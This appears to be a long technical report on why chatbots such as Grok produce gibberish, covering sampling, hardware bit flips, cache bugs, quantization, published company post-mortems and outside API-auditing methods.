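High temperatures disrupt real models less than this example suggests, because real models' scores vary much more and most tokens score far below the plausible ones. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to classify texts, and its combined accuracy score fell only from 0.657 at a temperature of 0 to 0.650 at 1.5. At 2.0, outputs often strayed so far from the required format that the researchers could not find the labels in them. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), problems appeared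 at about 1.6, where some answers began coherently, then drifted into unusual symbols, fragments of several languages and incoherent text. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports nonsensical answers above 1.8. The threshold depends on the model, but all three studies suggest that text can stay usable over a wide range of temperatures and then break down quickly.

### How one bad token misleads later steps

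If the software picks "bicycle" as the capital of Australia, the model then has to continue a sentence that resembles hardly any of its training text. Its scores for the next token are likely to be closer together, which gives other unsuitable tokens a better chance. After a dozen such tokens, the text looks like word salad, and the most likely continuation may be more word salad. This could explain the answers that began well and then drifted, although the high temperature was also adding new errors at every step.

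A single error usually does much less harm. Huang, Di and Li (*Not All Errors Are Equal*, 2026) ran three small models on 13 tasks and flipped one bit per run, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so any change in the answer came from the flip. Average accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on mathematics and coding. Later layers corrected many of the errors, but had less chance to when the flip occurred in the last three or four layers.

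Errors in the first few tokens of the answer were also harder to recover from than later ones. In one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. Accuracy stayed near 100 per cent at most positions but fell by up to 10 per cent at two of them. The reasoning probably depended on the tokens at those two positions, as it would on a number in a calculation, whereas an error in a word like "the" would do little harm.

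Whole paragraphs of word salad are more likely to come from an error that recurs at most steps, or one that stays in the weights or the cache, than from a brief, one-time error.

### Choosing tokens and turning them into words

A wrong sampling setting is the simplest possible fault. If an engineer types a temperature of 2 instead of 0.2 and no filter removes the unlikely tokens, a model that otherwise works will produce symbols, word pieces and scraps of other languages. Every request with that setting is at risk, so asking again rarely helps. Other products that use the same model can work normally if they send their own settings.

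If a top-50 filter is still working, the software chooses among fifty tokens that fit at least loosely, and in an English answer most of these are ordinary English words or pieces of them. At an extreme temperature it chooses among them almost evenly, so the text would consist mainly of real words but would soon become incoherent.

Settings can also leak from one request to another. Liu and colleagues describe a bug in llama.cpp, a program for running language models, in which the sampling code shared a variable between requests when each request needed its own. Whether a fault like this appears depends on the traffic, so a second attempt may succeed.

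The code that finds the top tokens can also fail. OpenAI and Anthropic have both traced bad output to errors in how their systems selected tokens. A large service may divide this search among several chips or use a faster approximate method. If the code loses the highest-scoring token, the user gets second choices, which are often real words that don't fit. If it returns the wrong positions in the list of tokens, the output is arbitrary. Such a bug may appear only on one type of chip or at certain traffic levels, so trying the same prompt again can work.

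The chosen token is a number, which software must convert to text. If the software looks that number up in a different model's vocabulary, the screen shows the wrong words even though the network produced a sensible answer. One wrong word doesn't lead to another, because the displayed text is never fed back into the network.

A wrong lookup turns the output into a simple cipher. If "the" turns into "cheese" once, it does so every time. With enough text, an investigator could check whether a few odd words appear as often as "the" and "of" do in normal English. The failure would be constant, and it would affect only one product if each product converted its own text. Vocabularies also contain pieces of words and text in other scripts, so the output would be unlikely to consist only of complete English words.

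Broken characters suggest a fault in the step that joins tokens into text. A token can hold part of a character, especially in emoji and non-Latin scripts, and code that joins the parts wrongly produces a replacement symbol. Liu and colleagues found only three bugs in this step, one of which garbled characters when the program ran as a server but not on the command line. They found 12 in the step that splits the user's text into tokens. If that step fails, the model receives scrambled text and may write a fluent answer that doesn't address the user's question.

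### Arithmetic errors on certain chips

A defective chip can return a wrong result without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. Some of the best field evidence comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which trains language models on graphics processing units (GPUs). *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training, only three of which caused a visible failure.

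The defects were permanent but caused errors only intermittently. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every offline test after a restart, then failed again a month later.

At the rate Lei and colleagues reported, a company running 10,000 GPUs for a year would find about 33 faulty ones. This is only a rough guide for a chatbot, because answering users loads chips differently than training does. The rate also fell as ByteDance removed bad hardware, from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to 5 in the second.

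Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance by rerunning the work that had exposed each defect. Some chips gave a wrong result every time, others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. The errors depended on the type of calculation and the numbers involved, which helps explain why standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective chips. Temperature readings and memory error counts looked normal. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in testing before the chips entered service, and 40 per cent appeared about a year after. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta has also found silent data corruption on AMD's MI350X chips.

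The damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on which bit flips. In float16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the bit that most affects a number's size turns 0.5 into 32,768. When Huang and colleagues flipped that bit, one model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell to 62.79 per cent, while flipping other bits left it between 80.46 and 92.89 per cent. In bfloat16, a format with a wider range, the equivalent flip turns 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. Experiments that flip only one bit may also understate the damage. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in the circuits of a GPU, found that most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit.

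Software can also cause arithmetic errors on chips that work properly. Serving programs use specialised routines called kernels to speed up calculations on each type of hardware. Gu and colleagues attributed 24.5 per cent of root causes to kernels and another 19.4 per cent to limits of numerical precision, such as accumulated rounding errors. A kernel bug can affect every chip of the same type, whereas a hardware defect affects one. In either case, a user may get a normal answer if the next attempt runs on different hardware.

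### Damaged, mismatched or over-compressed weights

Damage to the weights lasts longer than an error in one calculation, because the network reuses the weights for every token. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the weights of models with about 1 to 8 billion weights, at rates from one bit in a trillion to one in 10,000. At the lowest rates, the corrupted answers were mostly coherent sentences with faulty logic. In mathematics, higher rates led to mixed languages and unfinished answers, and still higher rates led to malformed or repeated tokens.

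In coding tasks the change was sudden. Once more than about one bit in a billion was flipped, all the corrupted answers were classed as malformed or repeated tokens. In a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, that rate is about 110 bits.

A few flips can do this much harm partly because some weights matter far more than others. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tested a handful of weights that earlier research had identified as critical. Setting them to zero in the model OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, which means it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were guessing among 42,024 equally likely ones. Yet its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, because choosing among four given answers is easier than writing one. An operator that checked its model only with multiple-choice questions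 could therefore underestimate the damage.

Operators also change weights on purpose. They often store each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization, to save memory and speed up answers. According to *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026), going from 16 to 4 bits made models gradually less accurate at recalling facts, but the right answer usually stayed among the top candidates. At 2 bits, accuracy dropped to zero and the right answer fell to a rank in the thousands. The models then wrote mostly very common tokens such as "the" and full stops. Such text consists of real words but is much more monotonous than word salad with a varied vocabulary.

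Missing layers can make a language model repeat itself. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed layers from several models and found that their text often became more repetitive, especially without certain early or late layers. Removing one layer made a model ramble after it had already given a valid answer.

Intact weights can also produce bad text if the serving program uses them wrongly. Gu and colleagues found that 25.5 per cent of root causes were errors in how a program had implemented or configured a model. The faulty sandwich bill came from one of these errors. Liu and colleagues describe engineers who converted a model to one number format, ran it with software set for another, and got wrong tokens. In another case, llama.cpp turned a broken model file into a new file without warning.

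A bad copy of the weights affects every answer from the machines that loaded it, so retrying helps only if the router sends the request to a different group of machines. If the operator installs the bad copy everywhere, it affects all users of that model.

### Cached data mixed up between requests

The cache holds the intermediate results that attention needs from earlier tokens. When many conversations begin with the same text, such as a system prompt, the serving program can save memory by letting them share one copy of that text's results. The program divides the cache into blocks and keeps a table of which conversation uses which block.

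*KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how a cache bug can make a model continue from the wrong text. One request finishes and leaves the stored results for the words "It is" in a block of the cache for other requests to reuse. A bug then marks the block as free, and the program gives it to a second request, which overwrites it with results for "I see". When a third request begins with "It is", the program's old records still point to that block, so the model continues as if the text had begun with "I see". Nothing crashes, because the block is a valid part of the cache. Cheong and colleagues reproduced 29 past cache bugs from vLLM and SGLang and found 8 new ones.

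*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) tested whether a cache bug triggered by one request could affect another user's answer. It ran mathematics questions alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the bug. The bug changed answers in ways that ordinary variation and normal shared traffic did not explain.

Most measured cache errors produced plausible text. Yamamoto and Matsuura had earlier found that flipping a bit in a cached system prompt changed many later answers without making them look broken. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), they flipped a bit in the cached system prompt of a Qwen model with 8 billion weights and measured how often a changed answer went from right to wrong. With one choice of bit, this happened to 2.3 per cent of changed answers on a coding test and 59 per cent on trivia questions.

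Larger mismatches do more damage. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) reports tests in which a model reused cached results from a different version of its weights. A small Qwen model's accuracy at judging the tone of a text fell from 89.3 to 75.0 per cent, while a version 64 times larger lost only 1.4 points. When the cached numbers were in the wrong format, the model's answer changed completely.

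A cache fault often depends on what other users are doing at the same moment, so it tends to be occasional, and a new chat may avoid it. A damaged stored copy of the system prompt is an exception, because every new chat that used it would read the same bad data. A product with a different system prompt could still work normally on the same machine. The damage may also persist. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that the rate of altered answers stayed level over 100 successive requests, and that in one test every answer changed.

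### Malformed prompts and flaws from training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a chat template as the code that assembles the model's input from the system prompt and the conversation. Training makes the model depend on an exact layout. Even a missing line break or an extra space can make a model perform significantly worse, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

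With a faulty chat template, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, write both sides of the conversation, or fail to stop. The sentences are usually fluent, because the weights and the sampling code still work. Word salad is less likely unless the template damages the text so badly that the model has nothing sensible to continue. The fault appears on every attempt and affects only products that use the template. It may be limited to one feature, such as file uploads, if only that feature adds the faulty part.

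A flaw from training is in the weights from the start. Hardware faults can cause one, because a wrong calculation during training may change the weights permanently. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that such faults could cause brief disturbances as well as lasting changes to the weights. The size of the initial disturbance does not reliably predict the final damage. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that faults in the part of attention that decides which earlier tokens matter caused smaller but more persistent harm than faults in several other parts.

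A training flaw is present in every product and machine that uses that version of the model. It should first appear when the operator switches to the new version and disappear after a return to the old one. Tests before release would probably catch a model that often wrote gibberish, so a flaw that they missed would more likely affect only unusual prompts.

### Telling the faults apart

The table lists the signs each fault would usually produce. These signs follow mainly from how each part works, and they can change depending on how the operator arranges its products and machines.

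| Fault | Typical text | Constant or occasional? | Does a new attempt help? | One product only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling settings | Symbols, word pieces and mixed languages; mostly real words if a top-k filter works | Constant wherever the setting applies | Rarely | Likely, if products have separate settings |
| Errors in picking the top tokens | Often real words in the wrong place; arbitrary tokens in bad cases | Often occasional | Often | Possible, if products use different hardware |
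| Token numbers mapped to the wrong words | Real words mixed with word pieces; broken characters if the joining step fails | Constant | No | Likely, if each product converts its own text |
| Arithmetic errors on certain chips | Anything from a fluent mistake to broken tokens | Occasional | Often, on other chips | Unlikely, unless products use separate machines |
| Damaged, mismatched or over-compressed weights | Fluent mistakes if mild; common words, repetition or malformed tokens if severe | Constant on affected machines | Only if it reaches other machines | Possible, if products use different copies |
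| Mixed-up cache | Usually fluent but wrong; may be nonsense if severe | Occasional | Often, in a new chat | Possible, if the fault is in a shared system prompt |
| Malformed prompt template | Fluent but off-task or unending | Constant, or tied to one feature | No | Likely |
| Flaw from training | Any kind, often after certain prompts | Constant for those prompts | Rarely | Unlikely, if other products use the same model |

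At least four of these faults can produce real words, so real words alone do not identify the fault. Several signs together narrow the possibilities more. If an answer consists of complete English words and a new chat on the same settings works, a wrong vocabulary is an unlikely cause, but an error in picking tokens is still possible.

Engineers inside the company can also experiment on the system, for example by switching off the randomness and changing one setting at a time. In the cases that Gu and colleagues studied, developers most often changed settings or built a small test that reproduced the bug, using each method in more than 60 per cent of cases. In about half, they compared the output with that of another program running the same model.

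Gu and colleagues automated that comparison in a tool called Ekka. It runs the same prompt through the faulty program and a trusted one, matches the corresponding parts of the network, and looks for the first point where their intermediate results clearly diverge. On a set of real bugs, it identified the cause on the first attempt 80 per cent of the time and cost an average of about $30 per case. The method requires access to the model and the serving code, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

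## What did other companies find when their chatbots broke down?

xAI has not published a post-mortem of the gibberish, meaning an account of what caused the failure and what the company changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu have published post-mortems of their own failures. In most of these cases the fault was in the software and hardware that ran the model, and the trained model itself was sound.

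### ChatGPT in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT began to give nonsensical answers. Some mixed Spanish and English, while others contained invented words or repeated the same phrase over and over (VentureBeat, 2024).

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the incident record on its status page, begins with a notice at 23:40 UTC on Tuesday. OpenAI had identified the problem seven minutes later, and at 07:14 UTC on Wednesday it said ChatGPT was operating normally. The record covers about seven and a half hours, but the first bad replies came before the first notice. Gizmodo reported that the incident ended at 11:14 a.m. Eastern time on Wednesday, nine hours after the time OpenAI gave. Gizmodo probably misread a Pacific time, since 07:14 UTC was 11:14 p.m. on Tuesday in California.

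OpenAI traced the nonsense to an update meant to improve the user experience. A bug in the step that chooses token numbers made the model pick "slightly wrong numbers", which turned into words that made no sense together. In technical terms, OpenAI said, inference kernels gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations.

The phrase "slightly wrong" is ambiguous because neighbouring token numbers can stand for unrelated words. OpenAI may have meant that the kernels miscalculated the scores, so that the software chose tokens that should have ranked lower. OpenAI did not name the kernels or configurations, or say how many users the bug affected.

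### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a much fuller account in McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The company was running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Each needs its own optimised code, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) noted that other engineers saw this variety as a challenge in itself. Three separate faults made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

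| Fault | Start | Repair | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% at the peak |
| Corrupted output on TPUs | 25 August | 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No figure |
| Errors in the search for the top tokens | 25 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | No figure |

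The routing error began while Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. The router sent some ordinary requests to these servers. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic divided traffic between servers made the error far more common, and two days later it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

The routing was also "sticky", so after one message had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI.

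Anthropic traced its chatbot's corrupted output to a wrong setting on TPU servers. An optimisation meant to generate answers faster sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. This put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

The fault in the token search was the hardest to find, and it began with rounding. Claude's software computed the probabilities of the next token in a 16-bit number format, but the TPU chips natively use 32-bit numbers. The compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed and left others at 16. As a result, the token with the highest probability could differ from one step to another.

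A simplified example shows how this can remove the best token. Suppose one step computes the top token's probability as 0.5012 with 32 bits, and the next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the next step holds the top token's probability in the 16-bit format, which rounds it to 0.5, it drops the token because 0.5 is below the 0.5012 cut-off.

Anthropic had noticed dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a second bug. The vocabulary was spread over many chips, and to save time the software used an approximate search for the highest-scoring tokens. The approximation was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but for some batch sizes and model configurations it returned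 completely wrong results.

The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact search and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency. It also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had been unable to reproduce the bug in that model.

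Anthropic's routine tests missed all three faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only the final answer can still pass. Each fault caused different symptoms, at different rates on different platforms, which made users' reports look contradictory. Anthropic also had no systematic way to match complaints with recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, its engineers did not at first connect them with the traffic change made that day.

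Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened an incident only in the first week of September, about a month after the routing error began. Anthropic said detailed user reports helped it isolate the bugs.

### Later post-mortems

OpenAI investigated its coding assistant, Codex, in October 2025 after several weeks of complaints. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), the company's report, describes several small faults and no single large one. One was a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model to tokens that fit a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training data, and the model then sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In the published example, an English explanation of code turns into Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected under 0.25 per cent of sessions.

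The engineers also tested each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines and took them out of service. They found that the software had been adding two extra line breaks to the model's input, but concluded that these did no harm.

In 2026 Zhipu published a post-mortem on its GLM-5 models, which had been producing garbled text, rare characters and repetition in complex coding tasks. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the post-mortem, says the engineers could not reproduce the problem on an ordinary set-up. When they simulated live traffic and increased the load, the errors appeared in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests.

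Zhipu used separate machines to read prompts and to write answers, and the reading machine passed cached results to the writing machine. When a request stopped early, the writing machine could give its cache space to a new request while the reading machine was still sending data for the old one. The late data overwrote the new request's results. Zhipu's fix makes the writing machine wait for a signal that no more data is coming before it reuses the space. The engineers also found a second bug, in which the calculation could start before the cached data had finished loading.

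The summary gives a failure rate of over 0.001 per cent before the first repair and below 0.0003 per cent after it. This doesn't fit well with 3 to 5 in 10,000, which is 0.03 to 0.05 per cent. Perhaps the test load was much heavier than normal traffic, or someone converted the figures wrongly. Either way the fault was rare, but Zhipu was handling hundreds of millions of coding requests a day. Even at 0.001 per cent, 100 million requests would produce 1,000 bad answers.

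Answers can also get worse when the serving system works properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced a month of complaints to changes in the company's products and found that its API was unaffected. On 4 March Anthropic had reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default. On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from a session left idle for an hour, but the software kept deleting it at every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April Anthropic told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Together with other prompt changes, this instruction made the model's code worse.

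The bug in idle sessions got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing. An unrelated display change suppressed it in most of the sessions Anthropic's staff ran, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. All three changes made Claude less capable, but Anthropic did not report word salad from any of them. In a statement to Fortune (2026), the company rejected the charge that it had not been transparent with users about these problems.

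A flaw from training produced a different symptom in OpenAI's models, which began mentioning goblins in conversations unrelated to fantasy creatures but kept their grammar intact. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) summarised the company's explanation that training for a playful "Nerdy" personality had rewarded this kind of language, and that the habit spread through every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

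### How companies catch bad output

Faults that produce error messages are the easiest to catch. In January 2026, servers with mismatched settings overloaded part of Anthropic's system, and users of Claude Opus 4.5 got errors instead of answers. The disruption lasted about two hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). Bad text doesn't produce an error message. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that silent changes in a model's behaviour take between a day and several weeks to detect, and recommends that operators track the distribution of outputs as well as the error rate.

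A company can limit the damage from a faulty change by releasing it gradually. If it first sends 1 per cent of traffic to the new software and compares the results with the rest, most users never see a fault that appears in the trial. After its problems of April 2026, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make its models less capable, along with "soak periods" in which a change runs for a while before wider release.

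A trial on live traffic also finds rare faults that a short test would miss. If a fault spoils 4 replies in 10,000, a suite of 500 questions has about an 82 per cent chance of missing it. At a service that sends ten million replies a day, a trial on 1 per cent of the traffic would include about 40 bad replies on the first day, though someone would still have to recognise them as bad.

Test questions are more useful if they take the same path as users' questions. Before September 2025, Anthropic did not run its regular evaluations continuously on its production systems, so they could miss a router that sent requests to the wrong place. The company said it would start running them there. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI also moved all its staff to the same set-up as its customers.

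After the Thai and Chinese characters appeared in its output, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to the tests it runs before deploying new software. That check would not catch Grok's gibberish, which consisted of ordinary English words. Software can also look for improbable text as the model writes it, by recording the probability that the network gave each chosen token. If the network is sound and only the sampling code is broken, text made of unlikely tokens stands out. But in Anthropic's corrupted output the wrong tokens had received high probabilities, so this check could have missed them.

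Zhipu detects broken answers using speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Zhipu noticed that the large model accepted very few guesses when its cache was wrong and it was writing garbled text. When it was stuck repeating itself, it accepted nearly all of them, because repetition is easy to predict. The company now stops an answer if the average accepted run is shorter than 1.4 tokens after the first 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate exceeds 96 per cent.

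A rule like Zhipu's would probably have stopped Grok's long reply to the user who asked for a PDF, since a small model is unlikely to predict word salad. The rule would have missed any gibberish shorter than 128 tokens, or about 100 English words. It is not known whether xAI uses speculative decoding or any similar check.

Most of these cases involved user reports, which are most useful when engineers can connect them to records. A screenshot on Reddit lacks that connection. OpenAI changed the feedback command in Codex to link each complaint to the exact conversation and the hardware that had handled it. Its engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

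### Why diagnosis takes so long

Privacy rules are one obstacle to finding broken answers. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from reading through recent answers to look for broken ones. If a user gets gibberish and starts a new chat without reporting it, there may be no example that anyone at the company is allowed to see.

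Random variation also makes failures hard to diagnose, because an engineer who repeats a failed request may get a good reply and learn little. In a troubleshooting guide, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, therefore recommends first setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness. If the problem disappears, the sampling settings are the likely cause. If it remains, the engineer compares the model with a trusted version, much as Ekka does automatically.

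Even at zero temperature, answers may vary a little because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order of additions inside a language model can depend on the type of chip and on how many requests share a batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

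Small drops in quality are hard to separate from this noise. For example, a fault might lower the true share of test questions a model answers correctly from 70 to 67 per cent. With 500 questions per run, chance alone typically moves the difference between two runs by about three points, as much as the fault does. The tester would need roughly 1,900 questions in each run for the drop to be twice the typical variation from chance.

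One example of word salad is enough to show that something is wrong, but it is hard to reproduce under controlled conditions. Anthropic's token-search bug depended on the batch, and Zhipu's depended on heavy traffic, so an engineer who sent the same prompt to a quiet test machine could have got normal answers every time.

### Can outsiders detect a fault?

Researchers have developed several ways for outsiders to check whether a company's API is serving the model it should. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares replies from the API with replies from a trusted copy of the model to test whether both sets could plausibly come from the same distribution.

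*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one reply from the API for each prompt. The tester scores that reply and ranks it among replies from a trusted copy of the model. If the two models are identical, every rank should be equally common over many prompts, so clustering at certain ranks suggests that they differ. The prompts resemble ordinary traffic so that a dishonest provider cannot recognise the test and send it to a better model.

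Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests that use only text worked poorly against subtle changes and providers that tried to avoid detection. *DiFR* (2025) gets much stronger results by also fixing the seed, the starting number that determines a program's random choices. With the same seed and prompt, a trusted copy of the model should choose nearly the same tokens as the provider, apart from small rounding differences. In experiments, the method reliably found sampling errors and simulated bugs.

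It also needed no more than 300 tokens of output to recognise models compressed to 4 bits per weight, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen bad sample a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't show how many false alarms there would be, because that depends on where the tester sets the threshold.

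Other methods compare an API with its own past responses, so they need no trusted copy of the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the token probabilities that some providers return with the text. The researchers requested a single token every hour from 189 endpoints (models offered by particular providers) for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The estimated cost was $0.14 per endpoint a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. The researchers asked Lambda and Nebius AI about earlier suspected changes, but both providers declined to give details, so most of the detections are unconfirmed.

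When an API returns only text, a tester can look for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a slight change in the model may alter which one appears. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) found suitable prompts for 53 of 93 endpoints and detected lasting changes at eight of them. In one case, the public changelog of the provider, Together AI, confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Checking an endpoint hourly would cost about $0.52 a year.

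Frequent testing can produce many false alarms. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms for each endpoint. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that tests endpoints every few hours and adds up the evidence from successive tests before reporting a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* counted a change only if behaviour had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more.

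That four-day rule would not have flagged Grok's gibberish, because the documented failures span only about two days. All these monitors also test APIs, but the complaints were about grok.com. Anyone without the model's weights can't run the tests that need a trusted copy. To detect word salad, an outsider would do better with a simpler program that submits easy questions on grok.com and flags any ungrammatical answer.

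### What probably went wrong with Grok

The published evidence fits a fault in Grok's serving system better than a flaw in a trained model. The table compares three possible causes with what users and news outlets reported. "Light model" here means a smaller or compressed model for cheap or free accounts.

| Report | Serving fault on some machines | Damaged copy of a light model | Flaw from training |
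|---|---|---|---|
| Real words without grammar | Good fit if the error is in choosing tokens | Possible with moderate damage | Poor fit, since tests before release should catch it |
| Only some users affected | Good fit | Good fit if few machines or accounts used the copy | Poor fit unless certain prompts trigger it |
| First noticed on Grok Lite | Possible if Lite had its own machines | Good fit | Possible if Lite had its own model |
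| No reports from X | Good fit | Good fit | Poor fit if X used the same model |
| Refreshing did not always help | Good fit with sticky routing | Good fit | Good fit |

A flaw from training could still affect only some users if only unusual prompts triggered it, but the known prompts have little in common. One person asked for a PDF and another typed a single slang word. TechCrunch also couldn't reproduce the gibberish, which counts against a flaw that ordinary requests could trigger.

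The closest precedent is the ChatGPT incident, in which kernels gave wrong results in certain GPU configurations and the words made no sense together. Anthropic's token search, which sometimes lost the best candidates and failed unpredictably, is another good match. Neither match is exact. ChatGPT also mixed languages and invented words, while the few Grok replies quoted in the press contain only English words. Post-mortems are also a biased guide, because companies choose which failures to explain and can explain only those they have understood.

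Whatever went wrong, the software still produced common words more often than rare ones. Among the fifteen words that Gizmodo printed from the PDF reply, "and" appears three times. If every token in a vocabulary of 131,072, the size of Grok-1's, had been equally likely, the chance that any token would appear three times in fifteen draws would be about 1 in 38 million.

This is evidence against completely random token numbers. It fits a nearly even choice among a limited set of candidates. It also fits a network whose scores still reflected how common each word is but not the context, as might happen with a badly scrambled cache. Looking tokens up in the wrong vocabulary is harder to rule out, because many vocabularies give low numbers to common words. A mix-up between two of them could turn common words into other common words, though probably with some word pieces among them.

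A temperature set too high is a less likely explanation, partly because the August replies differ from a known case of that problem with a Grok model. On a WordPress support forum, a user called allanmartel complained that answers from Grok 4.5 began normally but turned into gibberish after about four paragraphs, mixing English with scraps of German, Japanese, Korean and other languages. The problem went away when the user lowered the temperature from 1.2 to 1. The August replies had no such scraps, and the PDF reply was nonsense from its first words. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a filter that removed unlikely tokens could account for the missing foreign words.

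A damaged light model remains the strongest alternative. It would explain why users first noticed the fault on Grok Lite, why X seemed unaffected and why some people got gibberish again after refreshing. It would also explain TechCrunch's result if the reporters tested with a different kind of account. But nobody has shown that Grok Lite had its own model. If it did, and every machine had loaded the damaged copy, every Lite user should have received gibberish, and there would probably have been far more complaints.

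If only a few machines had loaded the bad copy, the two explanations would be nearly the same, because the model xAI trained would be sound and the fault would lie in how the company had compressed, copied or installed it. The fact that only one product seemed to be affected is also weaker evidence than it first appears. The Claude Code problems of 2026 were limited to certain products because Anthropic had changed those products. A change to grok.com's software could likewise have limited the problem to that site, though by itself it would be more likely to produce fluent errors than gibberish. The American Bazaar and Begeek, which reported that X was unaffected, may also have relied on a single source.

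One user's source links led to several working pages about reinforcement learning, which suggests that the software retrieved real results for the wrong query or attached results that belonged to something else. If it had chosen the wrong tokens when writing the web addresses, the links would most likely have been dead.

A cache mix-up could explain both symptoms. If another person's question about reinforcement learning got into the context, the model might have searched for that subject, and a more severe mix-up could have produced gibberish elsewhere. But the only evidence for this is one complaint, and an ordinary bug in the citation feature would explain the links just as well. If the text of the answer also discussed reinforcement learning, the wrong context would be the better explanation.

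xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, a week before the first dated complaints, but this timing is only weak evidence that the model caused the gibberish. xAI released two models in the six weeks before the gibberish, so about one day in three during that period fell within a week after a release. Developers could use Grok 4.6 through the API from the first day, yet the coverage doesn't mention any of them receiving gibberish, and xAI may not have put the model on grok.com by the time the complaints began.

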